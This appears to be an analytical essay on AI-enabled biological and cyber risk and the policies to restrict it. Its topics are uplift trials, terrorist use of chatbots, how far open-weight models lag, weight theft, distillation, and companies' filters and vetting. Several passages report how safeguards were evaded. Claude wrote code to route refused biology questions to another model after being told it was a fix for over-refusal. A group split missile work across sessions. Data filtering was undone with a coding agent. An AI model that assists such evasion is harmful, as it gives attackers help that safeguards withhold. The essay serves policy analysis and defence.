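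Few AI developers have run trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as having run one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Like Reflection's exercise, the trial tested planning but not laboratory work.

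No developer can test the whole path from using a model to having a biological weapon, because, as Guerra points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, someone would have to build the weapon. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same article that scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expects a shock in biology within a year, like the one Mythos caused in cybersecurity. The published trials neither support that timeline nor rule it out.

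### When the model can do the work itself

In a cyberattack, a model can read the error messages and try again, so the result doesn't depend on how well a person carries out its advice. This also makes the model's ability easier to measure. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments.

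Anthropic's June system card describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model on cyber tasks the company had evaluated. It scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as turning a software weakness into a working intrusion, but only modestly ahead of the earlier Mythos Preview. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model library Hugging Face on their own. The break-in shows that models can attack a real company without a person guiding each step, though no terrorist was involved. No comparable incident involving a model and a pathogen has been reported.

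Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion has four steps and an unskilled attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a model carries out every step and succeeds at each 80% of the time, the chance rises to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The improvement at each step is modest, but the gains multiply across all four. In a biological attack with the same number of steps and the same starting odds, a model that raised the chance of success to 80% on only the first step would raise the total to 10%.

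Criminals have so far gained less from AI than this arithmetic suggests they could. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) reports that researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde analysed more than 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and found many people experimenting with AI but struggling to get much out of it. Coding assistants were most useful to already skilled people, much as in biology. The safeguards in major chatbots also limited some harmful uses.

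The forum study describes what ordinary criminals managed with the tools they could get, not what they could do with a model like Mythos 5. Its finding about safeguards gives some support to restricting models, since criminals may have gained so little partly because companies refused to help them. The advantage of skilled users may also shrink as models take over more of the work, because naming a target takes much less skill than correcting a model's code.

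### Chatbots in an armed group

A July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other chatbots to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong afterwards. One former fighter said the group used to send 200 men into an attack but had learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

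Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders and supplied laptops. Both of the movement's factions set up AI units, which managed the accounts and answered questions that fighters passed up to them. Former members also said that trained users could get around the chatbots' refusals. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told the news agency AFP that jihadists had long used the internet, but that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new.

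The study cannot show how much any of this helped. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviewed the full report and found no platform records or forensic evidence linking the group to the chatbots. Juelich says she documents what former members believed about AI's effect but cannot measure the effect itself. Those beliefs could easily be mistaken. Former members might credit AI with improvements that came from the foreign trainers, who presumably knew something about fighting as well as chatbots, or from what the group had learned from its own defeats in an insurgency in its seventeenth year.

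Even so, their accounts are consistent with the laboratory trial. Boko Haram already had experienced fighters and bomb-makers, so it could act on a good suggestion the same week. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, says in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI is more likely to make such groups better at what they already do than to give them new kinds of weapon. Some of the former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI stayed conventional.

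The AI units are also relevant to Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organisation. They had trained staff, equipment and rules about who could ask what. This suggests that a violent group can build an organisation around a new tool while staying hidden. Running a biological laboratory in secret would still be much harder, because its staff would need scientific training and months of uninterrupted work.

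Restricting frontier models would probably have prevented little of what the former members described. They said the group began using chatbots in 2023, when the best models were far weaker than today's, and much of what it asked for was general advice on tactics. To prevent this kind of use, a government would need measures that cover ordinary chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use for harmless purposes.

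### How the weakest stage sets the value of a restriction

The evidence suggests that models help more with planning than with laboratory work. To see what that means for a policy of restriction, suppose that an attack has only two stages. Without a model, a group has a 20% chance of making a sound plan and a 5% chance of carrying out the laboratory work. With one, the chances are 50% and 7%. These numbers are invented, except that the improvement in the laboratory is a factor of 1.4, close to the estimate by Hong and colleagues for a typical task. The chance of completing both stages is

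without the model: 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%

with the model: 0.5 × 0.07 = 3.5%.

A restriction that kept the model from every such group would prevent 25 successes in 1,000 attempts. Most of the increase comes from help with planning, which alone would raise the chance of success to 2.5%, while help in the laboratory alone would raise it only to 1.4%. Across the trial's uncertainty interval, the chance of success with the model would range from about 1.9% to about 6.6%.

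The model makes success 3.5 times as likely in this example, but a government cannot work out from that ratio how much a restriction is worth. In the next table, the planning figures and the factor of 1.4 stay the same, and only the difficulty of the laboratory work for the group changes.

| Chance of laboratory success, without and with the model | Overall chance without the model | Overall chance with the model | Successes prevented per 1,000 attempts |
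|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 2.5 |
| 5% and 7% | 1% | 3.5% | 25 |
| 50% and 70% | 10% | 35% | 250 |

The ratio is the same in every row, but the restriction prevents 100 times as many successes in the last row as in the first. If nearly everyone fails at the laboratory work, better plans add few successes. This is the strongest reason to doubt that restricting models matters much today for novices. But if each success could start a pandemic, even 2.5 more successes per 1,000 attempts would be terrible.

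The last row could describe a group with trained biologists. When such a group has the model, one attempt by it adds as much risk as ten attempts by groups in the middle row. Public discussion tends to focus on the lone novice, as did the laboratory trial, but Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers concerns people nearer the bottom of the table. If a restriction can keep the model from a few capable groups, that could be the main reason to have it.

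Material controls such as screening and police work can move a group up the table. If they cut the chance of success in the physical stages to a tenth, restricting models prevents a tenth as many successes. But better models could move the group down the table. A model that raised laboratory success from 5% to 50% without improving the plan would raise the overall chance from 1% to 10%. It might do so by watching through a camera and correcting mistakes, or by directing laboratory robots. That kind of ability would be the most valuable one to restrict.

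A government would have trouble noticing in time if a model added much to an attacker's ability. Knowledge tests are quick to run but are weak evidence of how someone would perform in a laboratory, and trials in a real laboratory are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, newer biology systems had already reduced some of the errors that had held the participants back. Officials who wait for a clear trial result before restricting a model may get it only after the model has spread.

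The calculation also assumes that groups cut off from the newest model have no AI. If they can use an older model that raises the planning chance to 40% and the laboratory chance to 6%, their overall chance of success is 2.4%. Keeping the newest model from them then prevents 11 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 25. Restricting access prevents fewer successes as freely available models get closer to the best ones, and Guerra told RAND that the open-weight models her team tested were already quite comparable to frontier models.

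## How long a dangerous capability stays with a few developers

Keeping the newest model from attackers prevents little harm once they can get something nearly as good elsewhere. An ability that first appears in one company's hosted model can reach other people by five routes:

- another developer trains its own model to the same level, usually for much less than the first one cost;
- a developer publishes the weights of a model that has the ability;
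- someone steals the weights;
- a rival trains a model on the hosted model's answers, a technique known as distillation;
- a specialised biological design tool, which was never a frontier model, supplies part of the same help.

A restriction lasts only as long as the fastest of these routes takes. Officials who judge each route separately can easily be too confident. If each had a 15% chance of opening within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would open is

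1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%.

However, the capability can spread without reaching terrorists. Another developer who gains it through retraining or distillation may keep it behind the filters of a hosted service, and a thief may sell stolen weights or keep them secret. Only publication gives the capability to everyone, so how soon it reaches someone who will publish it matters most.

### Why an old ability gets cheaper

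In 2017, training a program to label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, an average fall of almost fourfold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to better chips, which provide more computing per dollar, and better algorithms, which need less computing to get the same result.

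Pilz and colleagues name the two effects in Choussat's example of the developer with 1,000 chips. The access effect is that more developers can reach any given level of capability, and the performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

A leading company can therefore stay ahead for years without keeping any one ability to itself. That lead is enough for selling software, but it does not stop an attacker whose weaker model is good enough to help make a contagious pathogen. The lead protects the public only if defenders can use it, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that defenders always can. They warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

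The lead may also shrink, because performance on some tasks has a ceiling, and once the leaders reach it, everyone else catches up. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and larger budgets have barely improved accuracy since. Advice on how to reproduce a known pathogen might have a similar ceiling, because there is only so much to know about it. Designing a new pathogen probably has a much higher ceiling, if it has one at all.

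Secrecy can keep a capability with a few developers for longer. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished discoveries to spread only through leaks, staff who change jobs and researchers who find the same thing independently. The cost of developing a given capability should then fall more slowly for outsiders than for the companies that make the discoveries.

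### How fast the price falls

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Anson Ho and others (2024) found that it fell by a factor of about 3 each year from 2012 to 2023. They looked mainly at pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems, have since become much more important.

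In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the computing needed to reach a given level of ability as falling by a factor of 6 a year, as a central estimate. They placed 179 models on one scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. To measure how much ability extra computing adds, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, which shared a training recipe but differed in how much computing Meta had used. They attributed the industry progress that extra computing didn't explain to better algorithms.

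The result depends heavily on the Llama generation used. The estimated fall is 4 or 5 times a year with two of them and 20 with the third. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range is 1 to 50. A figure of 1 would mean that better algorithms had not reduced the resources needed to reach old abilities.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper considers only models that reached some level of ability with less computing than any earlier model. Across levels, the computing needed fell by a median factor of 16 per year, while an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusts most is 60. For the following year, the author forecasts a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance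 that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

To turn a yearly fall into a waiting time, let C be the cost of training a model with the dangerous ability today, B the budget of the attacker (or of whoever supplies the attacker), and r the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C ÷ rᵗ. It matches the budget when

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r).

The table applies this to a model that costs $1 billion today, a round figure chosen for illustration.

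| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Years until it costs $100 million | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A group like Aum Shinrikyo could afford a million dollars, but it would also need engineers who could train a model. At the MIRI author's forecast rate of 20 times a year, the group would wait 2.3 years, with an 80% interval of 1.3 to 10 years.

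The published estimates measure computing rather than money, so they leave out the falling price of chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4 times a year. Including this raises r from 3 to about 4.2 and shortens the longest wait in the table from 6.3 years to 4.8. If r starts at 6, the million-dollar wait drops from 3.9 years to 3.2, and if r starts at 60, it hardly changes.

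For proliferation, the right rate is that of the developer who can catch up at the lowest cost, because one careless developer is enough. This favours the higher estimates. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed in an online discussion of the MIRI post that 3 is too low for this kind of progress. However, a developer with little money may train its model to do well on the tests that researchers use to compare models. Such a model can match an older one's score without being as useful to somebody whose experiment has failed. Rates between 6 and 20 seem sensible for planning, and they imply that a developer with a million dollars would have to wait roughly two to four years.

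That is too short for the earlier hypothetical comparison, in which model controls had to last almost six years out of ten to do better than controls on materials. The delay in practice is much shorter still, because attackers can wait for someone richer to publish a model instead of training their own.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch scores models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when no closed model was clearly better. The four-month lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than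 the closed model it is catching up with.

The lag can be months even though the formula gives years, because the companies that publish the best open-weight models have large budgets. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. In Epoch's data, the two models scored 148 and 150 on the index, a difference within the margin of error, but Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing. That implies the computing needed fell faster than even the 60-times estimate suggests, though this is one pair of models and Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5's computing speculative.

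The lag is probably longer than four months on real work. Developers can train on public tests, or on material that resembles them, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse when the questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It also found that the lag had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. The analysis says the lag is probably even longer on real tasks, but calls this speculation. The lag also varies by subject. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

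Researchers have measured cyber ability better than any other dangerous capability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June and matched the best closed models of February on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as a model from the previous November.

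Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier on its overall measure. AISI had found the same model comparable on short cyber tasks to a closed model released five months earlier. The two institutes used different tests, and neither figure is precise enough for the difference to mean much.

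All these figures describe past gaps, since researchers can measure a gap only after an open-weight model has closed it. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It also failed in all 41 attempts to use a known flaw in Chrome's software to take full control of the program, while the best models succeeded about 20 times.

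The averages can understate the danger, because an attacker who can run a model cheaply and repeatedly may need only one success. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so repeated failure was less risky than it would be against a real company.

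Neither Epoch nor AISI measured the lag in biological ability. Epoch's index is based on general tests, many of them in mathematics, coding and reasoning. AISI tested only cyber skills and says that its results don't support inferences about other abilities. The lag in biology could be longer, because a developer can leave virology out of a model's training without making it worse at code. It could also be shorter if models soon reach the limit of how useful advice on known pathogens can be. A proper estimate would need trials like that of Hong and colleagues on both open and closed models, because the relevant measure in biology is how much a model helps a person at a laboratory bench.

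### Safeguards on a published model

The best available evidence on open-weight models and biology is still the 2026 RAND study by Guerra's team, which found that these models are close to the frontier and that their safeguards are cheap to remove. Guerra concluded that many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards, but she also stressed that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack.

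Some models refuse dangerous requests far less reliably than others, even before anyone removes their refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models on biology requests that they should decline for the general public. The scores of the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points. Even an open-weight model with a perfect score would offer little protection if its refusals are as easy to remove as RAND found.

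One reply is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from language models' training data. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions chosen to stand in for knowledge of biological threats. When the researchers tried to restore that knowledge with further training, the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

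Training a model specifically to resist tampering is a big improvement on earlier methods. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one such method withstands hundreds of training steps, while ordinary refusal training fails after a few. The post still calls the remaining barriers frighteningly low. It adds that AI agents can now do much of the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, so safeguards increasingly protect models only by making removal expensive.

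The expense is still small. *The Open-Weight Problem* mentions that *Deep Ignorance* used models with 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. As a rule of thumb, training a model that size on 300 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day. The filtered models withstood that much training, but a determined group could do much more. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger, so retraining it would cost more, but it may also be better at working out facts that its developer left out of its training data.

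Filtering training data also cannot stop a user from giving the model scientific papers. A capable model might explain a paper on a virus well even if its training data included none. The attacker would still need to find the right papers and know which to trust. That could stop a novice but would hardly delay a trained virologist, who already knows the literature.

Guerra wants safeguards that survive tampering but told RAND it was unclear whether anyone would ever achieve them. She pointed out that people get around the safeguards on closed models too. But an operator can fix a hosted model for every user at once, which nobody can do for copies people have already downloaded.

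### Biological design tools

The lags above don't apply to biological design tools, because these tools never depended on frontier-scale computing. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that this is at most a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-5 took more than 600,000 times as many operations as AlphaFold. A rule that covered only models trained with as much computing as GPT-5 would miss every tool of this kind.

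Such biological tools have been of limited use to terrorists because operating one takes both programming skill and enough knowledge of biology to judge the output. General-purpose models are beginning to supply the programming skill. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) found that agents built on language models could choose suitable biological tools and begin to use them. They think this could reduce the expertise needed to use such tools, but they tested only these first steps and recommend testing whether agents can produce useful designs.

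The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data to make it safer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a small case study in which a person with no biology expertise used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to undo this precaution. In a separate study, Scale AI and several research groups found that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model even after developers filter the data, and that common techniques can recover it.

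These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, but that paper tested language models, while Evo 2 is a model of genetic sequences. A language model trained without virology has to learn the whole subject from scratch, whereas a genetic model has less to learn because it already knows from the rest of biology how genes work, and viruses share much of that machinery. Filtering training data may therefore be a better safeguard for chatbots than for biological design tools. Neither study on Evo 2 showed that the altered model could design a working pathogen.

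Anyone who wants to put missing knowledge back into a model needs data to train it on, so governments could also intervene by restricting that data. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers endorsed a proposal in *Science* to restrict access to some pathogen data. According to Newsmax, they want rules like those for medical records, which approved scientists can study but the public cannot download. The rules would cover only a narrow set of new data that could make misuse considerably easier, and most biological data would stay open. In her interview with Axios, Guerra was concerned about open data as well as open biological tools.

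Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who co-wrote the proposal, noted that some developers already voluntarily leave virus data out of their models. But as long as the data are public, somebody else can add them back. She also acknowledged that experts have not agreed on how to identify dangerous datasets, so a government would have to settle that before writing the rules.

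The proposal has the same weakness as a late restriction on weights, since nobody can recall genomes that are already published. It would be most effective at limiting access to future data, such as measurements of how particular changes affect a virus. It has an advantage over restrictions on models because few laboratories produce the most sensitive data, and many of them depend on government money, which a ministry can make conditional on how they share their results. The authors warn that access rules must not shut out scientists at poorer institutions or in poorer countries.

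### Theft and distillation

A restriction could end suddenly if someone stole the model's weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND led by Sella Nevo proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who go after easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, level 4 most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 most of the operations those agencies prioritize most highly.

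The security level a company needs depends on whether the concern is terrorism or rivalry between states. A government that steals a model to help its own companies or army has good reason to keep it from terrorists, whereas a gang or a disgruntled employee might sell it to anyone. Level 3 would therefore prevent many of the thefts that could arm a small group, and it is much easier for a company to reach than level 5. But someone could steal the model again from the government that stole it. Hackers took an intrusion tool from the National Security Agency, which has far more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company.

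The risk accumulates with time and with the number of companies that hold a dangerous model. If five companies each have a 5% chance of a theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft within three years is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%.

With twenty such companies, the chance of a theft is 95%. The 5% is invented, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft by the end of 2025. But the calculation shows how quickly the danger grows if each new developer gives thieves another target, as Choussat warns.

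A rival can distill a hosted model without a break-in by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 per account, no more than a busy programmer might make in a few weeks, so each account could look ordinary by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the companies they accused.

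It is unclear how much distillation contributes to the short lag. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so the waiting times based on the rate of 6 times a year don't account for distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is weaker at attacking software than its general ability would suggest. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser test, while the leading American models averaged 76%.

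If distillation is the explanation, that is mildly encouraging, because a rival can copy only the answers the hosted model gives. If that model refuses questions about how to enhance a pathogen, the rival gets nothing on that subject to train on, however many accounts it opens. Distillation would then spread general reasoning faster than the most dangerous specialised knowledge. But a model that reasons well can apply that skill to published biology, so a company that blocks dangerous answers still cannot be sure what its rival's model will be able to do.

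### What the open-weight developers publish

The length of the open-weight lag depends largely on which model weights a few companies decide to publish, and many of them withhold the weights of some models. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5, a hosted model that scored nine points higher on Epoch's index. Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026 but keeps its Gemini models hosted. That month Meta, whose Llama models once led the field, released Muse Spark only as a hosted service. Alibaba published a large Qwen model in July 2025 but did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, which followed in September. The companies may withhold weights more for sales than for safety, since a company cannot charge much for a model that others can run themselves.

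Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests, but Moonshot still published the weights. The licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Its main conditions are that some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that large products have to display its name. Neither condition applies to internal use, and a terrorist would ignore both.

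Size is more of a practical obstacle than the licence. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold in memory. A small group would have to buy a rack of expensive chips or rent them from a company that might check the group's identity. This obstacle also shrinks as developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

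DeepSeek's framework of December 2026 is the clearest sign of a change. In it, the company accepted that a model can be safe to host but unsafe to publish. Transformer has argued for going further, with common standards that set clear thresholds for open release, better safeguards and a more resilient society.

Withholding one company's model achieves little if other companies keep releasing theirs. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3, attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which completed 11 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. That difference matters, but any of several companies could have erased it with its next release.

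Restraint by all the well-funded developers would delay attackers much longer. If every company able to spend $100 million on a model refused to publish one above a dangerous level, attackers would have to wait for a smaller developer to do so. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 6-fold a year, a capability that costs $1 billion today would come within reach of a $10 million developer after 2.6 years. Open-weight models now trail by four to seven months. If developers with $10 million held back too, a $1 million developer would need another 1.3 years. If costs fell 60-fold a year, that extra wait would be about seven months. Lowering the budget threshold also increases the number of developers who would have to agree, and a release by any one of them would end the wait.

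## Whether companies can keep dangerous help from their users

Until somebody publishes an equally capable model, an attacker who wants help from the newest one has to go through the company that hosts it. The company can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, monitor accounts, check who its customers are, and limit the most dangerous abilities to people it has vetted. These controls have to stop a few people who may try very hard to get past them, without turning away too many of the millions who mean no harm.

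### What each control can detect

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can judge them only from the conversation. It cannot check whether a user who claims to be developing a vaccine has a laboratory, or what a piece of software is really for. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a developer wanted software that would send another company's more permissive model the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code after the developer described the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

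Filters check the conversation separately from the model, so they may still block a request that fools it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write rules about what to allow and block, produce training examples based on the rules, and train the filter on those examples. When the filter blocks a biology question to Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead.

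Filters are better at recognising a dangerous subject than a dangerous project split into ordinary requests. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over many sessions so that the purpose wasn't clear from any one of them. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through.

Account monitoring can reveal how separate requests fit together, because staff can review several weeks of an account's activity. Anthropic eventually found the Yemeni group and banned its accounts. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that worked without Claude. Monitoring usually catches people after they have received some of the help they wanted. That is a bigger problem in biology, where a few good answers might be enough, than in a months-long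 software project.

Monitoring also requires an AI company to store what its customers type, but Anthropic has agreed with some businesses to store nothing. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models used such an agreement to hide its traffic. Anthropic now stores data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is also introducing a system, described in *Made with Fable 5.1*, that keeps the data in storage the customer controls and by default has the customer's own staff do any human review. That review could catch a rogue employee, but if the customer's managers were responsible for the misuse, their own staff would be reviewing it.

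A company can use identity checks to verify who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A reseller used one account that Anthropic investigated to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals stole a legitimate customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Bans also achieve little if new accounts are easy to get. Operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba copied Claude's reasoning through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first.

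Trusted access adds evidence about a user's employer and work. In May 2025 Anthropic was already manually vetting the users it exempted from its filters, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and protected information well. But this is mostly evidence about the institution, so Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed. The group that got into Mythos through a vendor did so without being vetted.

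### One model with two levels of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to the defenders in its Glasswing programme, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In June it released one new model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. The other version, Mythos 5, went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.

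American export controls led the company to suspend both versions within days. When Mythos 5 returned, it went first to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. Anthropic has kept the same split for versions 5.1 and 5.2, released in September and November.

Splitting a model lets a company sell it before the company can reliably tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Fable 5 came out with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers who never ask about biology.

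OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

In October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals. The new programme has three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes:

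| Tier | Who can join | Work it allows | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Teams protecting their own systems, infrastructure operators, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting weaknesses | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and weaknesses | A few days |
| Red Team | Company and government teams and testing firms, but no individuals | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | Possibly a few weeks |
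| Specialized | A small group authorised to test power grids, flight systems, bank transfers and the like | The widest range, with the fewest blocks | Each applicant, together with the US government |

Anthropic tested the filters at each of these access levels by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. For users without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

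ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that those 34 successes are effectively the same as the model's 67.6% success rate without safeguards. The Red Team tier still blocks some uses, such as deploying ransomware, but for most of this work Anthropic relies on vetting users and monitoring those it admits.

The perfect score without special access is encouraging, but the test was small. A filter that missed 5% of attempts would still stop 50 independent attempts in a row about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The 50 attempts here were repeats of only ten tasks, so they provide less evidence than independent attempts would. The test also measures whether a model can carry out an operation, not whether an expert can trick the filter.

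Trusted access for biology is newer. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all vet users before giving them access to advanced abilities. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program had enrolled its first participants by August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, and in September only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Dario Amodei said in June that AI companies could build on drug companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous material. That would give vetters stronger evidence to check than a job title, because a company with an approved high-containment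 laboratory has already passed an outside inspection.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a filter

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets an answer that was very likely harmless anyway, a narrow one gets a particular kind of dangerous help, and a universal one works for a whole class of dangerous requests.

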